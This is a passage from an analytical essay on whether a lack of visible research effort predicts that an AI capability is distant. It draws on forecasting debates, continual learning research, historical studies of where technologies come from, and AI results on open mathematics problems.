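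In the cases where a capability arrived unexpectedly, other people had already made the expensive parts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that people had written for one another, using processors descended from video game hardware. DeepMind relied on protein structures that laboratories had deposited over decades. Models learned the skills behind exploits largely by being trained to write ordinary software. Computer companies and microscopists were likewise already improving the parts of brain emulation that arrived on time, for their own customers and colleagues.

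The first nuclear reactor is an exception, because it arrived within four years of the discovery of fission even though it needed uranium and graphite much purer than industry normally supplied. A government at war paid for both. A missing part delays a capability only until someone decides to pay for it. That decision usually creates a research program with staff and suppliers that an outsider may notice, but a capability that emerges as a by-product of other work doesn't need its own staff or suppliers.

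Three cases chosen because they are well known cannot establish a rule, and it is easy to find a common trait in failures afterwards. Sandberg and Bostrom's table is better evidence because they sorted the capabilities in 2008, before anyone knew which would arrive. They expected the most trouble with capabilities that nobody else had a reason to work on, and 18 years later most of the trouble is with those capabilities.

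## The current dispute over a successor to language models

Sandberg and Bostrom could list the parts that a brain emulation would need, but there is no agreed list for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think, learn and solve problems about as well as people can. Forecasters still apply the argument from absence to AGI. They usually argue that language models cannot become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm (a basically different way of building AI), and that AGI is far off because few people are working on one.

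### An exchange on the EA Forum

In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on October 16, 2025, Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%. Bouchard mostly argued that scaling up language models would not produce AGI, but a short passage near the end dealt with the paradigm that would succeed them. Bouchard wrote that nobody knows what that paradigm is or how long it will take to discover, and that even if someone found it soon, it was "extremely unlikely" to get from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

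Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied the next day. Byrnes also thinks language models will not become AGI, so the two disagreed only about the successor. He asked readers to imagine hearing a prediction in 2018 about an approach that then amounted to a paper or two. The prediction was that within seven years the approach would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers, and AI would go from failing an eighth-grade science test to solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes wrote that readers would have called this absurd, but it came true with language models.

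Byrnes concluded that a new paradigm might take a long or a short time to reach AGI, so forecasters should widen their error bars. He also believes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will seem to come almost out of nowhere, with only obscure papers until it is imminent, but he told readers they could reject this stronger claim.

Bouchard answered that if language models lead to AGI, they have already had seven years without getting there, and most people who expect them to succeed think they need more than another two years. If they do not lead to AGI, Bouchard argued, their history shows that AI can improve a lot in seven years, but not that it can reach AGI in that time.

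Byrnes replied that a probability below 10% needs a reason and that there was none in the post. He would start somewhere near 50%. Bouchard agreed, called the estimate an intuition, and offered other past cases for comparison. One was the roadmap that the AI researcher Yann LeCun published in 2022. Two years later, LeCun said that carrying it out would take "at least a decade and probably much more".

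| Comparison | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Byrnes's example) | 2018 | 2025 | 7 |
| LeCun's roadmap to human-level AI | 2022 | 2034 or later | 12 or more |
| Backpropagation to AlexNet | 1970 | 2011 | 41 |
| First model neurons to AlphaGo | 1943 | 2016 | 73 |

Backpropagation is the method most neural networks use to calculate how each weight should change. AlexNet, published in 2012 (a year after the date Bouchard gives), was the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular. The two longest waits begin with a basic idea, whereas Byrnes's begins with a late refinement of several old ideas. If the wait for language models were also counted from backpropagation, it would be 55 years. Much of the wait for AlexNet was for faster computers and more data, which a successor to language models would have from the start.

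Bouchard also argued that unconventional research is underfunded. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that fundamental AI research is hard to fund, and Bouchard thought that a less famous researcher with the key insight probably couldn't get funding. A funding shortage is a good reason to expect delay, but it also makes the absence of research weaker evidence that the capability is far off, as commercial incentives did in Larson's version of the argument.

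On October 21 Byrnes conceded that a line of research takes well over seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence. He disputed only the claim that it takes that long from its *last* obscure paper, after which the results are impressive enough for everyone to notice. He guessed that this later stage would last two years at most. He added that the successor might already be ten years old, with nobody paying attention because it does nothing impressive yet.

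Byrnes's analogy supports his weaker conclusion. One fast case, picked because it was fast, doesn't show how often paradigms develop that quickly, but it makes a figure like 0.1% hard to defend. (Bouchard later said that the 0.1% was for AGI overall and that "extremely unlikely" had no number attached.) The number of candidates also matters. If 100 lines of research each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing AGI within seven years, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. But a shared obstacle, such as too little computing power, could stop them all, and nobody knows how many serious candidates exist.

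The analogy does not support the stronger conclusion and, if anything, counts against it, because the public had years of warning about language models, starting with GPT-2's crude summaries. Byrnes has a separate reason to expect less warning next time. He thinks the human brain needs much less computation than today's language models, an opinion he calls controversial.

Later results have weakened some of the evidence about language models in Bouchard's post. Bouchard expected "agentic" work to expose the models' failures, but within a year agents had translated half a million lines of Bun. Bouchard's next post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), is less vulnerable to such results. In it, Bouchard argued that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, and that a large set of skills learned slowly does not amount to it.

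### Continual learning

Among other things, language models lack what researchers call continual learning. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Lampert and colleagues, 2023) defines the field's aim as models that keep learning from new data and accumulate knowledge without forgetting what they learned before. Today's language models stop learning in this sense when they are released, because their developers then freeze the weights. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading notes from a separate database, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

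Simply leaving the weights free to change causes catastrophic forgetting. Take a model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1). If it is then trained to answer 3 for the input (1, 0), gradient descent raises the first weight to 3 but doesn't change the second, because its input is zero. The model now answers 4 for (1, 1). If the trainer mixes the old example with the new one, the weights can settle at 3 and −1, which gets both right. Developers use the same remedy on real models, but they must keep supplying old data along with the new.

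Another workaround, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. It takes little compute and works for modest changes. Companies have also given models tools for looking things up and longer context windows, which let them take in more text at once. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks scaling such systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that better note-taking alone will make this "prosaic" continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

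Byrnes thinks that notes cannot substitute for updating a model's weights. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he proposed training a language model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicted that it would fail on hard questions that the books don't answer directly. The subject's concepts build on one another, so a reader has to grasp matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A transformer processes its text in a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, and Byrnes argued that these are too few to build up the whole subject. The weights don't change between tokens, so the textbook remains as unintelligible as before. A human student changes while reading, and after some weeks the same page makes sense.

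A commenter replied that the model can write down its conclusions and read them back, which removes the limit on the number of steps, and that it might learn to explain a matrix to itself in a form its early layers can absorb at once. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook can teach eigenvectors to a complete beginner in one pass. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this, but thought more training might fix it. They also doubted that automating AI research requires learning a whole new field, since models already know the relevant fields from pre-training.

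According to Byrnes, nobody had run the experiment. It would be expensive but informative, because it tests the claim that existing methods cannot produce a capability. Larson made the same kind of claim about abduction, though Byrnes bases his on a specific limit in the architecture. Even if Byrnes is right, his argument only rules out learning through the context window. He also doubts that developers can make language models usefully update their own weights, but he left that out of the post.

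### Who is working on it

Continual learning has visible research programs, including several designs published by Google. Titans, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines weights that change quickly with others that change slowly. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* added a sleep phase meant to help a model absorb new facts without losing old ones.

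Sutton has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. LeCun's group at New York University works on world models, which predict what will happen in an environment. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes one that adjusts during planning if its predictions don't match the world. In China, Mind Lab wants to make training a model as easy as using one, according to 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026).

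It is false that few people are working on this capability, so a skeptic has to argue instead that progress is slow or that nobody knows how to achieve it. There is some evidence for both. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". The Nested Learning test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google did not test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, doubted that the method was enough.

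Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. That prediction has failed, or nearly failed, since Google Research still described deployed language models as largely static in late October. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues, however, that methods that update the weights may be closer than people assume.

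A count of these programs could also overstate the effort, because many of them may be working on a different problem under the same name. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* goes further and says that researchers spent years on the wrong problems. If that is right, decades of publications are weak evidence that the remaining problems are hard, since few people have attempted them.

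### How fast could effort move?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) accepts the skeptics' premise but disputes what they infer from it. He asks how large a change AGI would need, then estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which is sixteen years old, should take about sixteen.

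Those are middle estimates, and Alexander is more interested in the early end of the range. If an advance is *a* years old and nothing else is known, a standard version of the rule puts the chance of a successor within *t* years at *t*/(*a* + *t*). This chance reaches 25% after three years for the transformer, or 3/(9 + 3), and after a little over five for deep learning, which matches Alexander's figures. He points out that even people who expect language models to become AGI mostly think it will take about that long.

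Brooks is much less hopeful about replacements. In his 2026 scorecard, the roboticist explains that today's networks consist of simple artificial neurons that researchers had developed by 1960. He forecasts that by 2036 there will be several candidates to replace them but no clear winner, because he thinks moving from a laboratory demonstration to a system that works at scale takes much longer than everyone assumes. He still expects plenty of people to look for something better, since current models cost billions of dollars to train and need more than a terabyte of memory.

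Brooks and Alexander disagree less than they seem to, because they have different replacements in mind. Alexander's rule gives a low probability for the kind that Brooks describes:

| What the successor must match | Age in 2026 | Chance within 7 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 years | 44% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 30% | 38% |
| The artificial neuron | 66 years | 10% | 13% |

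The rule only expresses ignorance, and its answer depends on the starting point chosen. It also estimates only the chance that someone *invents* a successor, while AGI would require that the successor be the right one and that somebody develop it. Still, a skeptic who says that AGI needs a new paradigm has to say which row they mean, because the first two do not support "extremely unlikely".

Alexander expects the development stage to be short. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. In his view, if scaling stalled, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress would then resume. A quick change of direction is plausible, since OpenAI published Codex, its code-generation model, about fourteen months after the GPT-3 paper. But Codex used the same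 kind of network as GPT-3, so OpenAI already had the tools and knew how to train it.

A commenter in the forum exchange argued that companies have tuned their software and equipment for language models, so a different method would run into its own bottlenecks. Byrnes replied that some tools would carry over, just as general cloud computing software had helped language models. How much carries over depends on the successor. A new way of updating a transformer's weights could use nearly all the existing software and equipment, while a replacement for the artificial neuron might not run efficiently on the same chips.

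Alexander also says that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. Google's papers suggest that he overstates this for research, though it may be true of the largest training runs. Where he is right, the lack of a large program at these companies shows that scaling still works, but it is little evidence of how far away the next paradigm is.

Brooks's own record gives some support to the idea that the successor is already in print. In January 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers about it. He counts language models as that thing, since the transformer paper appeared in June 2017. This is a little generous, because language models are deep learning. He also had no idea in 2018 that it would be language models, so a forecaster can be right that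 the key paper exists and still be unable to identify it.

### When AI does the research

All these arguments use headcount as the measure of effort, and so does the definition of a research program as sustained work by several people. That was reasonable while people did all the research. If one researcher can direct hundreds of AI agents, that researcher could run a large project without hiring anyone, and a company could move much of its effort to a new paradigm in a day.

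Alexander expects AI to speed up the search for a successor. He writes that no other science has ever gained researchers as quickly as AI has, and he expects this growth to speed up further once AI systems can contribute. He therefore treats the estimates from Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

How much AI can contribute depends on what the research requires. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argued that language models are good at using concepts from their pre-training data but bad at inventing new ones. He cited people doing very innovative work who report that the models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. The commenter who debated him thought AI research still offers many easy improvements that need little new understanding. That may be true of improving language models, but it is less clearly true of developing a successor.

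If Byrnes is right, AI will help more with developing a new paradigm than with thinking of one. That would mainly shorten the period after the key paper, the period he and Bouchard were arguing about, and do less to make the paper appear sooner. But his evidence was informal and concerned the models of the time, and models are changing quickly.

A forecaster who wants to measure effort should therefore ask how much computing power goes into experiments on a new approach, as well as how many people work on it. Outsiders can find the people through papers and job advertisements, but it is much harder for them to find out what a company uses its computers for.

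## How often results come from research aimed at them

Tracking researchers and computing power helps a forecaster only if results usually come from effort aimed at them. Since the 1960s, several groups have tried to count how often that happens. Their counts differ widely, partly because they counted different things.

### Tracing technologies to their sources

The oldest method is to take a finished technology, list the discoveries and inventions it depended on, and ask what the people behind each one were trying to do.

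In Project Hindsight, which began in 1965, the US Defense Department studied where advances in its military systems came from. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), teams of specialists compared 20 weapons and other military systems with their predecessors, looking for science and technology that the older versions lacked. They traced each advance back to the point where someone had the idea and tested it, and identified 710 such events. In 61% of these, the goal was to meet the requirements of a specific system. In an earlier summary, two of the project's leaders, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson (1967), attributed only 0.3% of events to undirected basic research.

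About 60% of the advances used in the Minuteman II missile came after development began, as did about 41% of those used in the Lance missile. The military had approved Lance on the assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed, but some of it did not. People then produced the missing knowledge because the program needed it. This fits the assumption that a capability arrives only through work aimed at it.

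But the teams looked only at work done after 1945, and each had about three months per system. They also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted as much as a minor improvement to a fuse. Many of the systems relied on the transistor, information theory, inertial guidance and rocket propulsion. Most of the research behind these four advances was independent of any particular weapon, though the people guiding it knew what problems weapons engineers faced.

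The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules. It went back as far as the 1850s. Its history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial computer memories in the 1950s. About 70% of the events it recorded were "nonmission" research, done to understand something with no application in mind. Another 20% were research with an application in mind, and 10% were development. The study's main weaknesses are that it covered only five innovations and that a separate team classified the events for each, with few shared rules.

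The two studies looked back over very different periods, and the timing of the TRACES events makes it possible to estimate how much this mattered. Twenty years before each innovation, scientists had already finished about 70% of the nonmission research but only 38% of the research with an application in mind. Ten years before, the figures were 85% and 62%. Suppose there were 100 events in all, and that all the development took place in the last ten years:

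| Events counted | Nonmission | With an application in mind | Development | Nonmission share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| Last 20 years | 21 | 12 | 10 | 48% |
| Last 10 years | 10.5 | 7.6 | 10 | 37% |

A shorter period roughly halves the share of nonmission research but still leaves it far above 0.3%, so other differences must explain the rest of the gap. The Hindsight teams studied improved versions of existing weapons and kept counting through development, whereas the TRACES teams studied new civilian products and stopped counting when each product appeared. The two studies also defined basic research differently. A retrospective in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) adds that the sponsors had different goals, and each study favored the kind of research its sponsor paid for.

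The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps (1976) applied the method to medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*. They took ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery, and selected 529 articles as essential to those advances. In 41% of the articles, the scientists had not been working on a clinical problem. Comroe and Dripps set no time limit, but they and their advisers chose the articles already knowing which advances had resulted. A British group that tried to repeat the study in 2003 judged the method unreliable.

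Even if the 41% figure is only roughly right, most advances must depend on both research aimed at them and research with other aims. Suppose an advance needs ten steps, and each has an independent 41% chance of coming from research with another aim. The chance that all ten came from research aimed at the advance is then about 0.5% (0.59<sup>10</sup>), and the chance that none did is about 0.013% (0.41<sup>10</sup>).

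Someone forecasting the next five years cares mostly about the last steps, since the early ones have either happened or come too late to matter. Those last steps are more often deliberate, which helps the argument from absence at short range. Over thirty years it has much less support, because a search today would find little of the deliberate work and would have no reason to include the rest. (None of the three studies can say how often a capability arrives with no research program at all. They all began with products that somebody had deliberately finished.)

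### Where funded research ends up

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) starts with research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and follows it forward, linking grants to papers and papers to company patents. Committees organized by scientific field score the grant applications, but institutes organized mostly by disease fund them. One institute may run out of money at a score that another can still fund, so some projects get funding while others of similar quality do not. The economists used these nearly random differences in funding to estimate what the extra money produced.

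An additional $10 million in NIH grants led to between two and three more patents, about half of them for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for. Because each of those patents counts toward another disease, someone who followed only the NIH grants for a single disease would miss, on average, about half of the patents for it that resulted from NIH funding. However, a patent is not a treatment, and many of the other diseases may be closely related to the ones the grants were meant for.

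Weapons research spread in a similar way. Most of the Hindsight events began with one system's requirements, but engineers used over 80% of them in more than one weapon. The report also describes important scientific work by people who were not the recognized experts. In a sample of these cases, researchers knew what their colleagues were doing but disagreed about which approach was worth pursuing. The researcher who turned out to be right had left the group and found new funding.

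Shi and Evans (2023) looked for this pattern on a much larger scale in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*. They used tens of millions of papers and patents to model which topics usually appear together and which journals researchers usually cite together. Papers whose combinations had a low probability under the model were more often among the 10% most cited. These papers came most often from scientists in one field who solved a problem for readers in a distant field, much as DeepMind's machine-learning team did for biologists.

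This is some support for watching outsiders, but the data include only published work. They leave out, for example, a physicist who spent three years on a biological problem and gave up. Outsiders could write many of the best papers and still fail nearly every time they try. Citations also measure attention from other researchers, which is only loosely related to whether anyone can now do something new.

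### Counting attempts at general AI

Seth Baum (2017), a researcher on catastrophic risk, searched public material for active projects trying to build AGI and found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey and found 72. Some of the increase may come from a better search, since small projects are easy to miss.

The 2017 list included OpenAI and DeepMind, which within three years had produced GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. But these two made up less than a twentieth of the projects listed. Many of the others were small groups working on cognitive architectures (hand-designed models of how the parts of a mind fit together), which contributed little to today's leading systems.

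The survey looked only for attempts to build AGI, so it also left out the transformer, an essential precursor that Google researchers introduced that same year, mainly to improve translation between languages. Its count showed that people were trying to build AGI, which was worth knowing when the AI100 panel had just dismissed AGI as a near-term prospect, but it was little help in estimating how close any of them were.

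### Problems that few people had tried

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a problem is stated exactly in advance and a proof settles it. It also has many problems that few people have worked on. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands, and the British mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of more than a thousand of them.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems that the database listed as open. GPT-5 had found the solutions in old papers. "Open" in the database meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

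Feng and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind then ran a systematic check in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They applied an AI system to 700 problems marked open and settled 13. Eight already had published solutions, and the system found apparently new ones for the other five. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult.

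That is a striking result for 13 problems, but the other 687 remained open. A few of the problems were easy but neglected, while many were too hard for the AI systems of the time. Nobody knows how many of the 687 had stayed open because few people had tried them. Mathematicians seldom publish their failures, so a problem with no papers about it may have been tried by many people or by none.

Later successes are harder to attribute to neglect. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the conjecture. Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, and within days related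 techniques had solved other important problems. Mathematicians had also long worked on another problem that AI solved, number 1196 in Bloom's database, and on closely related problems.

In August OpenAI announced ten more advances, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the model solves most such problems or hardly any.

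In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems and disclosed how many problems it had given its model. The total was about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so the model got results on roughly 9% of them. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

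If the failures cost as much as the successes, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. No mathematician could work through such a list, but a company with a capable model can attempt every problem on it, including those that nobody finds interesting. The fact that nobody is working on a particular problem is then weak evidence that it will stay open. The relevant research is the work that improves the model, which need not address that problem.

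### Problems that many people had tried

The 372 results included 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as most important. If all 500 were among the 4,000 problems, the model got results on 18% of them and 8% of the rest. This is evidence against the idea that AI mostly picks up neglected problems, because we would then expect a lower rate on famous ones.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. At most 31 problems in 34 years is fewer than half a problem every six months, so the pace had risen at least seventyfold.

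Someone who extrapolated from the earlier slow progress would have been badly wrong about problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. The argument that a capability is far off because nobody is working on it did not apply here, because many people were working on these problems.

The ranking is an imperfect measure of effort. Many papers mention the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, because their results depend on it, but few try to prove it. Companies also have a reason to choose famous problems and spend more on them. One of OpenAI's October results ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been. The company said this result had not come from the standard procedure, and it presumably took far more than three hours. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in that region lie on a single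 line. Mathematicians had not imagined that anyone would prove such a strong partial result without proving the whole hypothesis. About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

Most of these results were also not counterexamples that a computer happened to find by trying many possibilities. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. In djbinder's ranking, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems and about a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

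Some of the solutions do show that earlier work can be far from the problem it helps to solve. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a trick he likes, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper on curvature. The trick and the paper both appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart". A forecaster looking for work on either problem would have had no reason to read a paper about curvature.

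### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters did not predict most of this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, so the estimate was about 28 years too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compares this and other forecasts with what happened. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

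Todd also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and was at 94% by September 2026.

A different group had judged the same test well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, most of them early in careers in AI, on a survey about the end of 2025. Their median forecasts, alongside two of Todd's, were:

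| What they forecast | For the end of | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (421 forecasters) | 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Coding repairs, SWE-Bench Verified (421 forecasters) | 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Security challenges, Cybench (421 forecasters) | 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of three AI companies (421 forecasters) | 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
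| Competitive programming, LiveCodeBench Pro (Todd) | 2026 | 23% | 53% a year early |

Recent forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast, but this is not a reliable rule. The 421 forecasters overestimated how well AI would repair code. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. The coding forecasts in the 2016 survey of AI researchers were a few years too late, but Alexander judged the survey's record across all 32 milestones to be "just right".

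The argument from absence can explain very little of this, because companies were openly competing on every capability in the table. Even the forecast of 2054 came months after DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so work on mathematical AI was already easy to find.

Todd gives two other reasons for his errors, both about the speed of progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure that the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also gave too little weight to proportional growth when test scores were low. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Two years later, it will be at 12% if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but at 64% if it keeps doubling. The score can't double forever, but most of the unexpected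 gain comes before growth slows.

Todd's third reason is closer to "nobody knows how". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many people reasonably expected the same, since nobody could explain how a model trained on existing mathematics would produce new mathematics. Researchers turned out not to need that explanation to build a model that could.

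Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters had written for their Cybench predictions. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, which might suggest that their models were dangerous, but the companies did the work and published the scores. Those forecasters overestimated how much companies would hide, whereas the usual mistake is to underestimate it.

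Forecasting records may still understate how often the argument from absence misleads people, because they rarely cover capabilities that nobody is pursuing. People usually think to ask about a capability because someone is already working on it or has built a test for it. For example, the 2016 survey's milestones did not include getting a language model to solve more problems by asking it to think aloud, so there are no forecasts of it to check.

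## Warning signs the argument misses

If nobody has thought to ask about a capability, a forecaster needs some other clue that it is coming. The table compares the five earlier cases in which a capability arrived sooner than most people expected. Its entry on security skills in 2024 comes from AISI, which reports that the best models then could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

| Capability | Was there a program? | Was it visible? | Who succeeded | Publicly known two years before | Assumption that failed |
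|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor, 1942 | Only Szilard until 1939, then several governments | From early 1939 to mid-1940 | Fermi's team, with government money | Uranium splits and releases neutrons | Only work aimed at it counts (before 1939); outsiders would know (after June 1940) |
| In-context learning, 2020 | Yes, in meta-learning | Yes | OpenAI, by another route | Matching networks, MAML, the transformer | Only work aimed at it counts |
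| Protein structures, 2020 | Yes, dozens | Yes | DeepMind, a newcomer | The first AlphaFold had won CASP | The present pace will continue |
| Code from descriptions, 2021 | Yes, mostly for small artificial languages | Yes, except OpenAI's | OpenAI | GPT-2, program synthesis, autocomplete | Only work aimed at it counts; outsiders would know |
| Writing exploits, 2026 | A few teams, mostly looking for flaws to repair | Partly | Anthropic, with a general coding model | Models could barely do beginner-level tasks | Only work aimed at it counts |

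The assumption that a capability arrives only through work aimed at it was wrong in four of the five cases. Seven kinds of clue could have helped a forecaster in at least one of them. But a clue is useful only if it is less common when a capability is not about to arrive, so each kind also has to be checked against capabilities that have not arrived, such as molecular manufacturing, brain emulation and household robots.

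### A general method that keeps improving

A forecaster can plot how several generations of a general method perform on tasks related to the capability and extrapolate the trend. Language models were improving steadily on such tasks before GPT-3, Codex and Claude Mythos Preview. But it is hard to predict a particular ability from the overall trend.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, reported that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computation, but that single abilities often do not improve as smoothly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the largest got 80%. A family of Google models hardly improved at writing programs over a hundredfold increase in size, then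 went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size doubled. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the conditions on any one day.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) measured how common such irregularities are by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores followed a simple curve on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped, fluctuated widely, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or fell as the models got better at general prediction. An ability that jumps does still arrive, but the general trend would have been a dependable guide to a particular ability less than half the time. Some of the irregularity also came from how researchers ran the tests. Scores on one common-sense test went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another.

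Short-range forecasts are more reliable than long-range ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models to draw a curve for each of six tests. For any given amount of training computation, 98% of models should score on or below the curve. They then checked each curve against models released in the following three months. On four of the tests, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. But in mathematics, new models kept scoring above the curve, so a forecaster using it would have underestimated progress in the subject where AI went on to surprise people most.

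A more flexible method reduces the error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a neural network trained on the progress of many other models predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard curves. But an average can hide the rare jumps that a forecaster most wants to know about. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the error of every prediction method tested, except one in which judges compared models in pairs, grew as new models pulled further ahead of the strongest model used for calibration.

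Even perfect knowledge of the method would leave some uncertainty about when a capability will appear. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models of five sizes, with ten copies of each that differed in their random starting weights. All ten copies of each of the two largest models learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but some copies of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though copies of the same size learned it at very different points in training. The researchers also took the attention patterns from just after a copy's jump in ability and put them into the version saved just before it, and the earlier version gained most of the ability. So most of what the model needed was already in place before the jump, and the remaining few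 components formed at a partly random time.

Steady improvement is also common where nothing arrives. Processors and microscopes improved throughout the 18 years in which brain emulation did not arrive.

### Data that already contain the skill

GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, Codex and Claude Mythos Preview all learned from data that other people had already produced. There was no similar data for molecular manufacturing, brain emulation or household robots.

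The existence of the right dataset separates these seven cases better than any other sign, although seven famous cases are a small sample and the right dataset is easier to recognize in hindsight. A forecaster can check in advance by asking whether someone could learn the skill by studying only those data. Video of people folding laundry, for example, doesn't show how hard they are gripping, which a household robot would need to learn.

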